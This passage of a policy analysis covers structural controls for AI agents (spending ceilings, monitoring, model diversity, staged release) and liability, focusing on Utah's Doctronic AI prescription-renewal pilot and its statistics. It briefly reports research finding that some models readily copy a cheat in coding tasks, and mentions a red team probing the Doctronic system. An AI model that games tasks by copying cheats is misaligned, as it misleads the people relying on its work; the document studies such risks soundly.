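The simplest answer to the £100 million problem is a limit on the total. If customers' agents normally spend £3 million a day in total, a daily ceiling of £6 million would reduce the maximum loss by 94%. The ceiling would sometimes stop legitimate payments, for example on the busiest shopping day of the year, and an attacker could use it up to block everyone else. The bank should therefore hold payments above the ceiling for review instead of rejecting them, and review rent and wages first.

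One bank's ceiling does not apply to other banks. If ten banks offer agents built on the same model, each with a £6 million ceiling, the total can reach £60 million. A card network could apply a limit across banks, but only if each payment identified the agent and its model.

A spending limit would not detect unfair lending or a harmful prescription. Somebody has to monitor outcomes across agents to detect these. Suppose a fault harms one patient in every 2,000 renewals. A clinic that renews 20 prescriptions a day would see one case every 100 working days and would probably treat it as bad luck. Across 500 such clinics, the fault would harm five patients a day, and anyone who combined the reports could see the pattern within a week or two.

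Using different models limits how far a single fault can spread. If the bank divided its customers equally among four unrelated models, a fault in one could cost at most £25 million a day. Such faults would occur about four times as often, so the average loss would stay the same, but the worst day would be less severe. Models from different companies may still share training data, a cloud provider or the software that connects them to the bank.

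Vaid's results suggest that models can differ greatly in how readily they copy a cheat, but they aren't enough to tell a bank which model to choose. Vaid notes that in another team's experiments on code, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. A bank would have to compare models on its own tasks.

A more radical option is to separate agents' markets from the rest of the economy. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify such markets partly by how separate they are, and expect a large agent economy with few barriers around it if the present course continues. A prepaid fund would be a modest barrier. Agents could trade freely with the money in it, but could not lose more than its owners had put in.

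Supervisory reporting would help authorities find concentrations before they cause losses. Each bank could report which model its agents use, how many customers they serve and the most they could spend in a day. A supervisor could then add up the maximum loss from a fault in any one model, which no individual bank can calculate. Quarterly reports would be far too slow to stop a fault in progress, so ceilings would still be needed.

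Different bodies could operate these controls in each sector:

| Control | Finance | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the total | Banks and card networks | Court filing portals | Prescription networks |
| Monitoring of outcomes | Lenders, and regulators across firms | Courts, by counting defective claims | Agent suppliers and pharmacies, by combining reports |
| Different models | Banks and their regulators | Law firms | Clinics and hospital groups |
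| Supervisory reporting | Central banks and financial regulators | Legal regulators | State and federal health regulators |

Finance is best placed to use these controls because central banks are already responsible for monitoring the whole financial system. Legal and medical regulators mostly oversee individual practitioners and products, so they would have to build much of this capacity.

### What financial authorities have concluded

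The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the dynamics between them. It also finds that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections within the financial system. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

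Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding, in which many agents make the same trade. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are studying AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated markets. Such simulations can show how a cascade might start, but the results will depend on which models and market rules the researchers choose.

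Britain's critical third parties regime gives regulators legal powers over suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In April the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A Treasury minister told the committee that the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026 on which suppliers to include. Regulators could use the regime to learn things about a model shared by many banks that they cannot learn by examining each bank separately.

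The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in June that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify risks to the financial system (Reuters, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). In October it completed 12 recommended practices for firms that adopt AI. One is to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval (Reuters, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026).

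The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is mainly for the boards and senior managers of individual firms, and does not set an international standard. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the consultation version was not written to address the risks of the most advanced models, although some of the practices would help with them. A bank could follow all 12 practices and still not know how many of its competitors' agents would make the same mistake on the same day. The FSB's monitoring work comes closer to that problem. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes how the FSB examined ways for authorities to track firms' reliance on a small number of AI suppliers.

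## Releasing an agent in stages and measuring the harm

Ceilings and shared monitoring limit the damage from an undiscovered fault. An organisation can also limit how many people an agent serves while measuring how often the agent goes wrong. If an AI agent harms one patient in 100, releasing it to 100,000 patients at once harms about 1,000 of them. Releasing it first to 250 patients, with a physician checking each decision, puts two or three at risk and gives the physician a chance to protect them. It is hard to decide when the results from the first group are good enough to justify releasing the agent to the next.

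Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, is a useful case because the state has published the contract, its exchanges with critics and some of the results.

### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive a rule so that a company can test an AI product, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. For 12 months, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals.

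The waiver protects Doctronic only while the company keeps to the terms, and the Office can end it at any time without giving a reason. An injured patient can still sue. Federal law also still applies because a state cannot waive it, although Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah had waived both state and federal requirements. The pilot could go ahead because the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the same report.

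A waiver differs from a licence mainly in its purpose. Utah grants waivers mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule should change, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The pilot's value therefore depends on the evidence it produces.

### How the system handles a request

The agreement sets out the steps of a renewal:

1. The patient opens an account, and an outside company verifies the patient's identity.
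2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. Software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system looks up the patient's latest prescription through Surescripts, a national prescription network. If the dose or schedule has changed, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
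5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The system may renew prescriptions only for the 192 drugs on a closed list, which includes vitamin E, heart drugs and antidepressants but no controlled substances. It may not start a drug or change a dose. It must escalate when it detects conflicting information, signs of a complication caused by the drug, or a case above a set complexity threshold. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

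Ordinary code can enforce the drug list, the identity check and the dose comparison. The other safeguards depend more on the model's questions and the patient's answers. The agreement does not define the threshold for complexity, so an outsider cannot tell how cautious the system has to be.

Doctronic may also have departed from the agreement, which requires it to pay for identity verification. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the company charged patients $4 a renewal, partly to cover that cost. The sum is trivial, but a regulator that relies on a contract has to check whether the company follows such terms.

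### The three phases

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly, and physicians review every one afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases each quarter.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would mean 100 reviews rather than 1,000. The signed agreement contradicts this. So does the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, which describes clinicians reviewing prescriptions soon after the AI issues them. The state's later list of changes to the contract does not include a cut to 10%.

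One change on that list makes the first phase stricter. Originally, all the drugs could move to the second phase together after 250 cases, an average of 1.3 per drug. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 cases, which is how Medical Economics had already described the rule in January. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will check 2,250 renewals in advance. But the class of drugs that prevent blood clots includes both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger drug, so 250 cases that were mostly aspirin would still be poor evidence about apixaban.

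The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate. The state must approve the move to the second phase, so it will have to decide what rate is high enough after seeing the results. A minimum set in advance would be harder to relax to fit the results.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

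| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72%) | 720 |
| The first physician agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but the second did not | 43 |
| Neither physician was ready to renew | 22 |
| AI escalated the request (28%) | 280 |
| The physician judged the escalation appropriate (69% of these) | 193 |
| The physician judged it overly cautious | 87 |

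Doctronic's own physicians did the review, according to Fierce Healthcare, which called the sample small but didn't give the number of cases. Without that number, readers can't tell how precise the 91% is. If it came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. With 500 recommendations, the range would be 88% to 93%.

The state also reported that at least one of two physicians supported the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cited this figure and concluded that the results looked "very reasonable". But a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the score. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91% of cases in which the first supported the AI, and had objected to one in 20 of them, both physicians would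 have supported only about 86% of the recommendations.

Some disagreement is normal, because physicians also disagree with each other. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. That is a point in the system's favour, but it doesn't show that the decisions were correct. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* notes that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about fainting, the AI and both physicians could agree on a harmful renewal.

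### Where the pilot stands

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from the reported disagreements between its AI and the physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

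Journalists obtained later data that Doctronic had given the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter, compared with 72% in the earlier results. Some patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a drug that was not on the list or gone to a physician instead, but Nonalgorithmic does not explain the gap. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events.

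Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the partnership began. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by the end of September, so at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 renewals. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the state says any continuation requires a new decision. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients and wrote that ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing Doctronic's figures for the state.

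### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises on doctors' licences, signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that every renewal needs a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

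The state refused the next day. Officials said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Their main argument was that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care.

That argument justified continuing the first phase but did not address the objection to the later ones. In the third phase, 90–95% of renewals would get no physician review. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, made the same distinction when it objected to AI approving renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The Board and the Office have since set up a joint working group, which gives the Board a say in new proposals before they start.

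### The dispute over health records

The system can access a patient's record of filled prescriptions, but critics doubt that it can access test results or a physician's notes. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found no public evidence that it can. They point out that "[r]ules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered three responses:

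- **Option A.** Doctronic could renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- **Option B.** Doctronic would recommend the same two steps, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Option C.** Nothing would change.

The Office chose Option B. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argued that ordinary renewals are often approved with just as little information. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can supply a short emergency refill from their own records.

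Both arguments have some force, but the comparison with pharmacists is weak. An emergency refill covers a short gap, and the pharmacist may know the patient. The pilot is for treating long-term illness, and the Office itself conceded that missing records matter most there.

The Office also argues in its memorandum that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but its own proposals contradict this. It proposes that patients have current test results on file before the system renews apixaban, and a recent blood test before it renews chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. Nonalgorithmic names two more drugs on the list that need blood tests for safe use, one for the thyroid and one for heart failure.

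The proposals for particular drugs are better than Option B. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the system would ask about bleeding and hand the case to a physician after any worrying answer, and it could at first supply only 30 days' worth. The patient would see a physician after about 90 days and then have a physician's review twice a year. Patients whose safety depends on a test would need to produce a health record, but those who take only an allergy tablet would not. The state has also removed two medicines from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

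### Evidence before launch

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, published the best-known outside critique in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, she found meaningful safeguards but little evidence gathered before the launch, and called for independent evaluation and public reporting.

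In its application, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI and the clinicians chose the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. It also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions, since diagnosing a sore throat has little to do with noticing that a long-standing drug has become unsafe. A company could test renewals more directly by running its system on past requests whose outcomes are known, before any patient depends on it.

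TechTarget reports that Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

### Stricter tests in newer pilots

Utah has since written numerical pass marks into other pilots. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, has an agreement to use AI to renew drugs such as common antidepressants, within limits that the Utah Department of Commerce has published. The pilot had not started by 2 December, when *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) described it as planned for this year. In October the state also approved Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels for it, in Utah's first pilot where AI starts a treatment.

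| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | One physician, first 250 in each group | One physician, first 250 | Two physicians, every prescription in the first stage |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Next stage | Review of all of the next 1,000 afterwards | Review of all of the next 1,000 afterwards; over 99% agreement | Weekly review afterwards |
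| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

A hard stop is a condition that must block the AI, such as pregnancy in the acne pilot. Nolla's system is also not allowed to treat children or severe acne, or to prescribe tablets.

Accounts of the acne pilot conflict on how much review it involves. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that October's new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Both can be true if "review" can mean checking a sample afterwards, because most patients in the last stage would then get a prescription that no physician had seen. The state's own descriptions also conflict. In one answer in its list of questions,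 it promises that a clinician reviews diagnostic work before it affects anyone's care, but elsewhere it describes stages in which only the first requires this.

Whether a system passes can also depend on the counting method. Doctronic's 91% would fail both Legion's test and Nolla's, while its 97% would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's.

Even a demanding pass mark lets some weak systems through. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 cases, Legion's AI can disagree with physicians in at most four. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% still has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. Reviewing the next 1,000 cases provides a useful second test, although those prescriptions will already have gone out.

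### What a run without harm proves

Agreement is only a substitute for what a regulator most wants to know, which is how often patients come to harm. The simplest evidence is a count of cases in which nothing serious happened. Suppose each renewal has the same independent probability p of causing serious harm. The probability of seeing no harm in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p for which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

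(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases with no serious harm | 95% upper limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 600 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A first phase in which none of 250 patients is seriously harmed is therefore compatible with an AI that seriously harms one patient in 100. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 patients are too few to establish that. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in its first nine months, and at that pace it would take more than 37 years to reach 30,000. A payment agent that makes 10,000 payments a day would reach 30,000 in three days, so a bank can measure rare errors that a clinic or a small law firm cannot.

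The formula also requires data on the AI alone, which the pilot does not provide while a physician reviews every renewal in advance. If the physician blocks a dangerous renewal, the AI has failed, but the patient is safe and no harm is counted. A clean record therefore reflects the AI and the physician together, and cannot show what would happen once the physician stops checking.

Repeat renewals by the same patient also make the count weaker evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the system misses a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with all three drugs, so three renewals for one person provide less evidence than three for different people.

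Harm can be measured only if somebody notices it. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes it learns of, but a patient whose kidneys fail four months later may go to a hospital where nobody knows about Doctronic. A renewal should count as harmless only after someone has contacted the patient or checked a later record. Each stage should also last at least as long as the harm takes to appear, because a one-week stage would miss damage that takes three months to develop, even if it covered a thousand renewals.

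Wrong decisions are more common than injuries, so reviewers can measure them sooner. If two physicians reviewed each of about 600 renewals and both objected to 13, the rate of serious disagreement was about 2.2%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 3.7%. If one in 20 of those 13 renewals would have injured the patient, the AI working alone would injure about one patient in 900. That estimate depends on two assumptions, but it is more useful than the absence of reported injuries for deciding whether to remove the physician.

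### What a monthly sample can find

In the third phase, the sample has to find what the earlier phases missed. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is harmful and the AI issues 2,000 a month. About two patients a month receive a harmful renewal. A 5% sample contains 100 renewals, and the probability that it includes at least one harmful renewal is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

A 10% sample raises this chance to 18%. After a year of 5% samples, reviewers would have had about a 70% chance of seeing at least one harmful renewal, and about 24 patients would have received one. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing one. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise the error, which they often do not.

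A random sample is still useful because it gives an unbiased estimate of how often common errors occur. To find rare errors, reviewers should add renewals that are more likely to be wrong, such as those for elderly patients, people on many medicines and anyone who went to hospital soon afterwards. They have to keep these cases separate from the random sample, or the measured error rate will be higher than the true one.

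### When the agent changes

Every calculation so far treats the cases as tests of one unchanging system. Doctronic's plans show how quickly that stops being true.

Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, because physicians had judged 31% of escalations overly cautious. The extra approvals would come from the harder cases, and the AI's record on easier ones is weak evidence of how it would handle them. Out of 1,000 requests, physicians thought 87 escalations were unnecessary. If the company loosened its threshold until the AI approved 87 more requests, and a physician would have held back one in five of those, about 17 more patients in every 1,000 requests would get a renewal they should not have had. The state said in May that it was in no hurry to see the system become less cautious.

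Pavelle also hopes to add new drugs, including some injectable ones, once the system has proved safe. Each new drug would start with no safety record of its own. A thousand good renewals of blood pressure tablets, for example, provide almost no evidence about an injected diabetes drug.

A new version of the underlying model can change decisions on every drug at once, so strictly the count should restart with each update. A company that updates its model every two months would then never reach 30,000 cases, so it needs a faster test. It can run the new version on thousands of stored requests without issuing any prescriptions, and have physicians examine each request on which the old and new versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 40 of 5,000 requests, the review takes a few hours. The company can then release the new version to a small group of patients with full review, and expand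 the release faster than it did for the original. This method misses errors that both versions make, and stored conversations cannot show what the new version would have asked.

The contract should therefore state which changes send the system back a stage. A new drug could return only its own group to advance review, and a looser threshold could return only the newly approved cases. The state requires something similar in its newer treatment pilots, where the AI must stop acting alone after a severe adverse event and every case goes back to a physician.

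### The missing human comparison

An accurate error rate for the AI would not be enough to settle whether Utah should allow AI renewals, because the professional standard also requires a human error rate for comparison. The Office's memorandum gives none for renewals. In it, the Office describes hurried reviews and incomplete records but acknowledges that there are few precise data on how closely clinicians look at each request. An error rate for ordinary renewals would show how far common practice is from the Board's description of how a renewal should work.

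To compare the AI with clinicians, the state could give the same requests to both, with the clinicians working at their usual pace and with their usual records. Independent physicians would judge both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the AI. Comparing Doctronic's customers with a clinic's patients would be less reliable, because people who choose a $4 online service may be younger, healthier or unable to get an appointment.

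The number of cases needed again depends on which outcome the state counts. If clinicians seriously harm one patient in 1,000 and the AI harms two, a study would need about 23,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If clinicians make a wrong decision in 2% of cases and the AI in 4%, about 1,140 in each group would be enough, and one state could run a study of that size.

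The comparison should include patients who get no renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's pilot addresses only some of the reasons patients don't take their medicines, and the estimate does not show how many deaths easier renewals would prevent. But patients may be better off with a system that makes slightly more mistakes than a physician if it prevents many dangerous gaps in treatment. To find out, the state would have to record how long patients went without their drugs under each arrangement.

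### Average and consistent performance

An average can also hide how a system behaves when it is given the same request again. Suppose two AI systems each decide correctly on 97% of 1,000 requests, trying each once. The first always fails the same 30 requests and always gets the others right. The second has a 3% chance of failing any request on any try.

If a request counted as correct only when a system decided it correctly ten times in a row, the first system would still score 97%, but the second would score only about 74% (0.97¹⁰), although it can decide every request correctly.

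A clinic can test whether its AI's failures are limited to particular kinds of patient or scattered across cases. It could submit each of 200 past requests ten times, changing the wording, the order of the patient's answers or the spelling of a drug. The AI would pass a case only if it made the right decision all ten times. If it scores 97% on single tries and 96% on this test, it fails on particular kinds of patient, whom the clinic may be able to identify and send to a physician. If it scores 97% on single tries but only 80% on this test, the failures are scattered, and a list of excluded conditions will not catch them.

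Inconsistency matters more when people can try again. Suppose the AI correctly refuses an unsafe renewal 97% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A patient who rewords the request and submits it ten times has a 26% chance of getting the drug. An honest patient might do this if they are running out of tablets and assume the first refusal was a mistake. Software can stop repeated attempts from succeeding by sending every later request for that drug to a physician after one refusal. Doctronic should be able to enforce this rule because its identity check is meant to stop one patient from using several accounts.

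## Who answers when the controls fail

Some errors will get past every control, and the people they harm will want compensation. Compensation cannot restore a damaged kidney, so legal responsibility is not itself a structural control. But it can prevent harm indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to install controls.

### When the prospect of paying prevents harm

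Suppose a lender's agent arranges 10,000 loans a year, and 1% of them are unsuitable and cost the borrower an average of £2,000. The harm comes to £200,000 a year. Checking every applicant's payslip would cost £50,000 a year and prevent 80% of that harm, or £160,000. A lender that looks only at its own costs will install the check if:

cost of the control < harm prevented × share of the harm the lender expects to pay for

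A lender that had to compensate every borrower would save £160,000 by spending £50,000 on the check. If only one borrower in ten complained and won, the lender would save just £16,000, so it would not run the check. The check becomes worthwhile once the lender expects to pay for about 31% of the harm. Rules that make it easier to claim can therefore prevent as much harm as rules that increase the compensation.

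The incentive disappears if the company cannot afford to pay for the harm. Suppose a start-up with £100,000 of assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing £10 million of harm. The expected harm is £100,000 a year, but the start-up can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is £1,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend £5,000 a year on a control that would remove the risk.

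The incentive also fails if the person who pays cannot prevent the harm. If an AI system sends prescriptions under a physician's name without review, the physician can do little except withdraw the name. Nobody pays if the victim cannot find out who was running the agent. Even people who know they will have to pay may not check the agent's work, as the penalties for lawyers who file invented citations have shown.

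### One unsuitable loan

Several companies usually contribute to an agent, and each may know only part of what went wrong. Suppose a customer who earns £1,900 a month asks a lender's agent for an £8,000 loan. The agent uses another company's tool to estimate income from bank statements. The tool counts a one-off gift of £1,200 as regular pay and reports an income of £3,100, with a low confidence score. The lender's action check blocks any loan whose repayments exceed 10% of income. Repayments of £290 a month are 9.4% of the reported income, so the agent arranges the loan. But the repayments are 15% of the customer's real income, and within months the customer cannot pay.

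| Party | What it knew | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | That the £1,200 was a gift, but not that the tool had counted it as pay | The answers on the application, and whether to accept the loan |
| Lender | Its own lending rules, but not how often the tool made this mistake | The agent's authority, the checks, and the choice of suppliers |
| Model developer | The model's general weaknesses, but not that this lender would use it to arrange loans | The model's training, documentation and updates |
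| Tool provider | That gifts sometimes confused the tool, but not that the lender ignored confidence scores | The method of estimation, and the warnings it gave customers |

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier legal scholarship to argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party both knows about a risk and can control it. In a chain of AI suppliers, the company that knows about a risk is often not the one that can control it.

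They give several reasons why a regulated firm may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential for commercial reasons, or not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when two products work together. In the loan example, the tool provider could reasonably think a low confidence score was enough of a warning, and the model developer could reasonably leave it to the lender to tell the model what to do with such scores.

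But a lender can guard against a mistake without predicting it exactly. It could have required a payslip whenever the confidence score was low, or tested the agent on old applications with unusual deposits. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that a firm cannot rely on a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions, and must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do.

### Sharing responsibility along the supply chain

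Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, but would also hold suppliers accountable based on each one's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and capacity to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

Contracts are one way to involve suppliers. The FCA already requires a firm that outsources important work to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to relevant data and premises. A similar rule for AI could have obliged the tool provider to tell the lender about the problem with gifts. But suppliers will probably resist promising how an agent will behave, because they cannot predict it well.

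Regulators could also supervise the largest suppliers directly, as Britain's critical third parties regime allows. Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object, and that regulators may lack the expertise to understand what the suppliers tell them. The EU's AI Act is broader and requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them. That information is generic, so the lender probably would not have learned from it how the model treats uncertain estimates of income.

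Someone must also decide what counts as a failure. Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation, which would let courts and regulators rely on evidence from experienced professionals. A loan officer could explain, for example, that anyone who saw a single payment of £1,200 would have asked about it. But an agent may make fewer mistakes than loan officers overall and still make some that no loan officer would. A court would have to decide whether to judge the agent by its average performance, which might leave this borrower with nothing, or by how it handled this loan.

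The proposal mainly concerns duties to regulators. Applying it directly to compensation could leave the borrower worse off, because each company would have a reason to blame the others and the borrower would have to work out who was right. The law can avoid this by deciding separately who pays the victim first and who bears the final cost.

### Four ways to assign the loss

The simplest rule makes the firm that deploys an agent answer for everything the agent does. The borrower then knows whom to pursue. The lender chose the agent, set its limits and earns the interest, and it can bargain with its suppliers. Regulators often take this view already. Reed and colleagues describe an automated system at the Dutch tax authority that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator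 rejected that defence.

A small lender, however, may have little power to bargain with a large model developer. It could end up paying for a fault it could not find or repair, while the developer has little reason to fix the model. This rule works best for firms the size of a large bank, which can demand information and better terms.

Another option is to move liability to the developer as the agent becomes more autonomous. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, takes this idea from British law on self-driving cars. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim when a car causes an accident while driving itself, and can recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Interface proposes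 five levels of autonomy for agents. The user would remain largely liable at the two lowest levels, and developers would bear more of the liability at the highest.

Making the developer liable whenever an agent acts alone has a clear advantage when the fault lies in the model, because the developer can correct every copy at once. But a car's manufacturer decides how autonomous the car is, whereas a lender can often decide that for its agent. The lender could therefore reduce its own liability by removing its human reviewers. A better rule would make each company liable for the choices it controls, so the lender would answer for removing the reviewers and the developer for a defect in the model.

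Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Most injury claims are instead governed by negligence, which requires the victim to show that the company was careless. That is hard when the evidence is inside a model the victim has never seen. Strict liability also removes a company's reason to avoid learning about faults, because ignorance is no defence.

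The main objection to strict liability is that a company would pay for the harm its agent causes but receive nothing for the harm it prevents. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, a prescribing agent injures one and saves five others from dangerous gaps in treatment. Its operator would have to compensate the injured patient and might close a service that does more good than harm. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify for a payment agent, whose customers pay for most of its benefits, than for a cheap medical service, where patients receive most of the benefit without paying for it.

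The EU has adopted a form of strict liability for some of these cases. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a defective prescribing system could claim without proving carelessness, but would still have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the borrower.

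Compulsory insurance can compensate people harmed by a company that cannot afford to pay. Law firms in England and Wales must have it, with minimum cover of £3 million per claim for firms set up as companies. The insurer generally has to pay the client even if the firm gave false information when buying the policy. Insurers can also encourage better controls by charging less to firms that cap their agents' payments or by refusing to cover firms that keep no logs.

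Insurers need past claims to set premiums that reflect a firm's controls, and few claims so far have involved agents. If the premium does not depend on those controls, insurance weakens the firm's incentive to install them, because the insurer pays for the mistakes. A single fault can also harm many clients. If an error in a law firm's agent costs 5,000 clients £2,000 each, the total loss is £10 million. The insurer might argue that all the claims come from one act and that it owes only £3 million.

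A combination would avoid most of these weaknesses. The firm that deals with the customer would pay first, whichever company caused the fault, and would have to carry insurance. It or its insurer could then recover money from suppliers according to what each supplier knew and could control. Suppliers should not be able to remove that right in their standard contracts, because small firms would have to accept the terms.

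### American bills and early court decisions

Some American legislators have proposed limiting the liability of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield developers of advanced models from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would also protect developers in exchange for disclosure. It would keep the ordinary malpractice standards for doctors and lawyers, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

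Disclosure helps a professional who can act on it. A lender that had read about the income tool's weakness could have added a check. But if disclosing a fault protected the developer from liability, the developer would have less reason to repair it, and the professional would pay for any harm the disclosure did not prevent.

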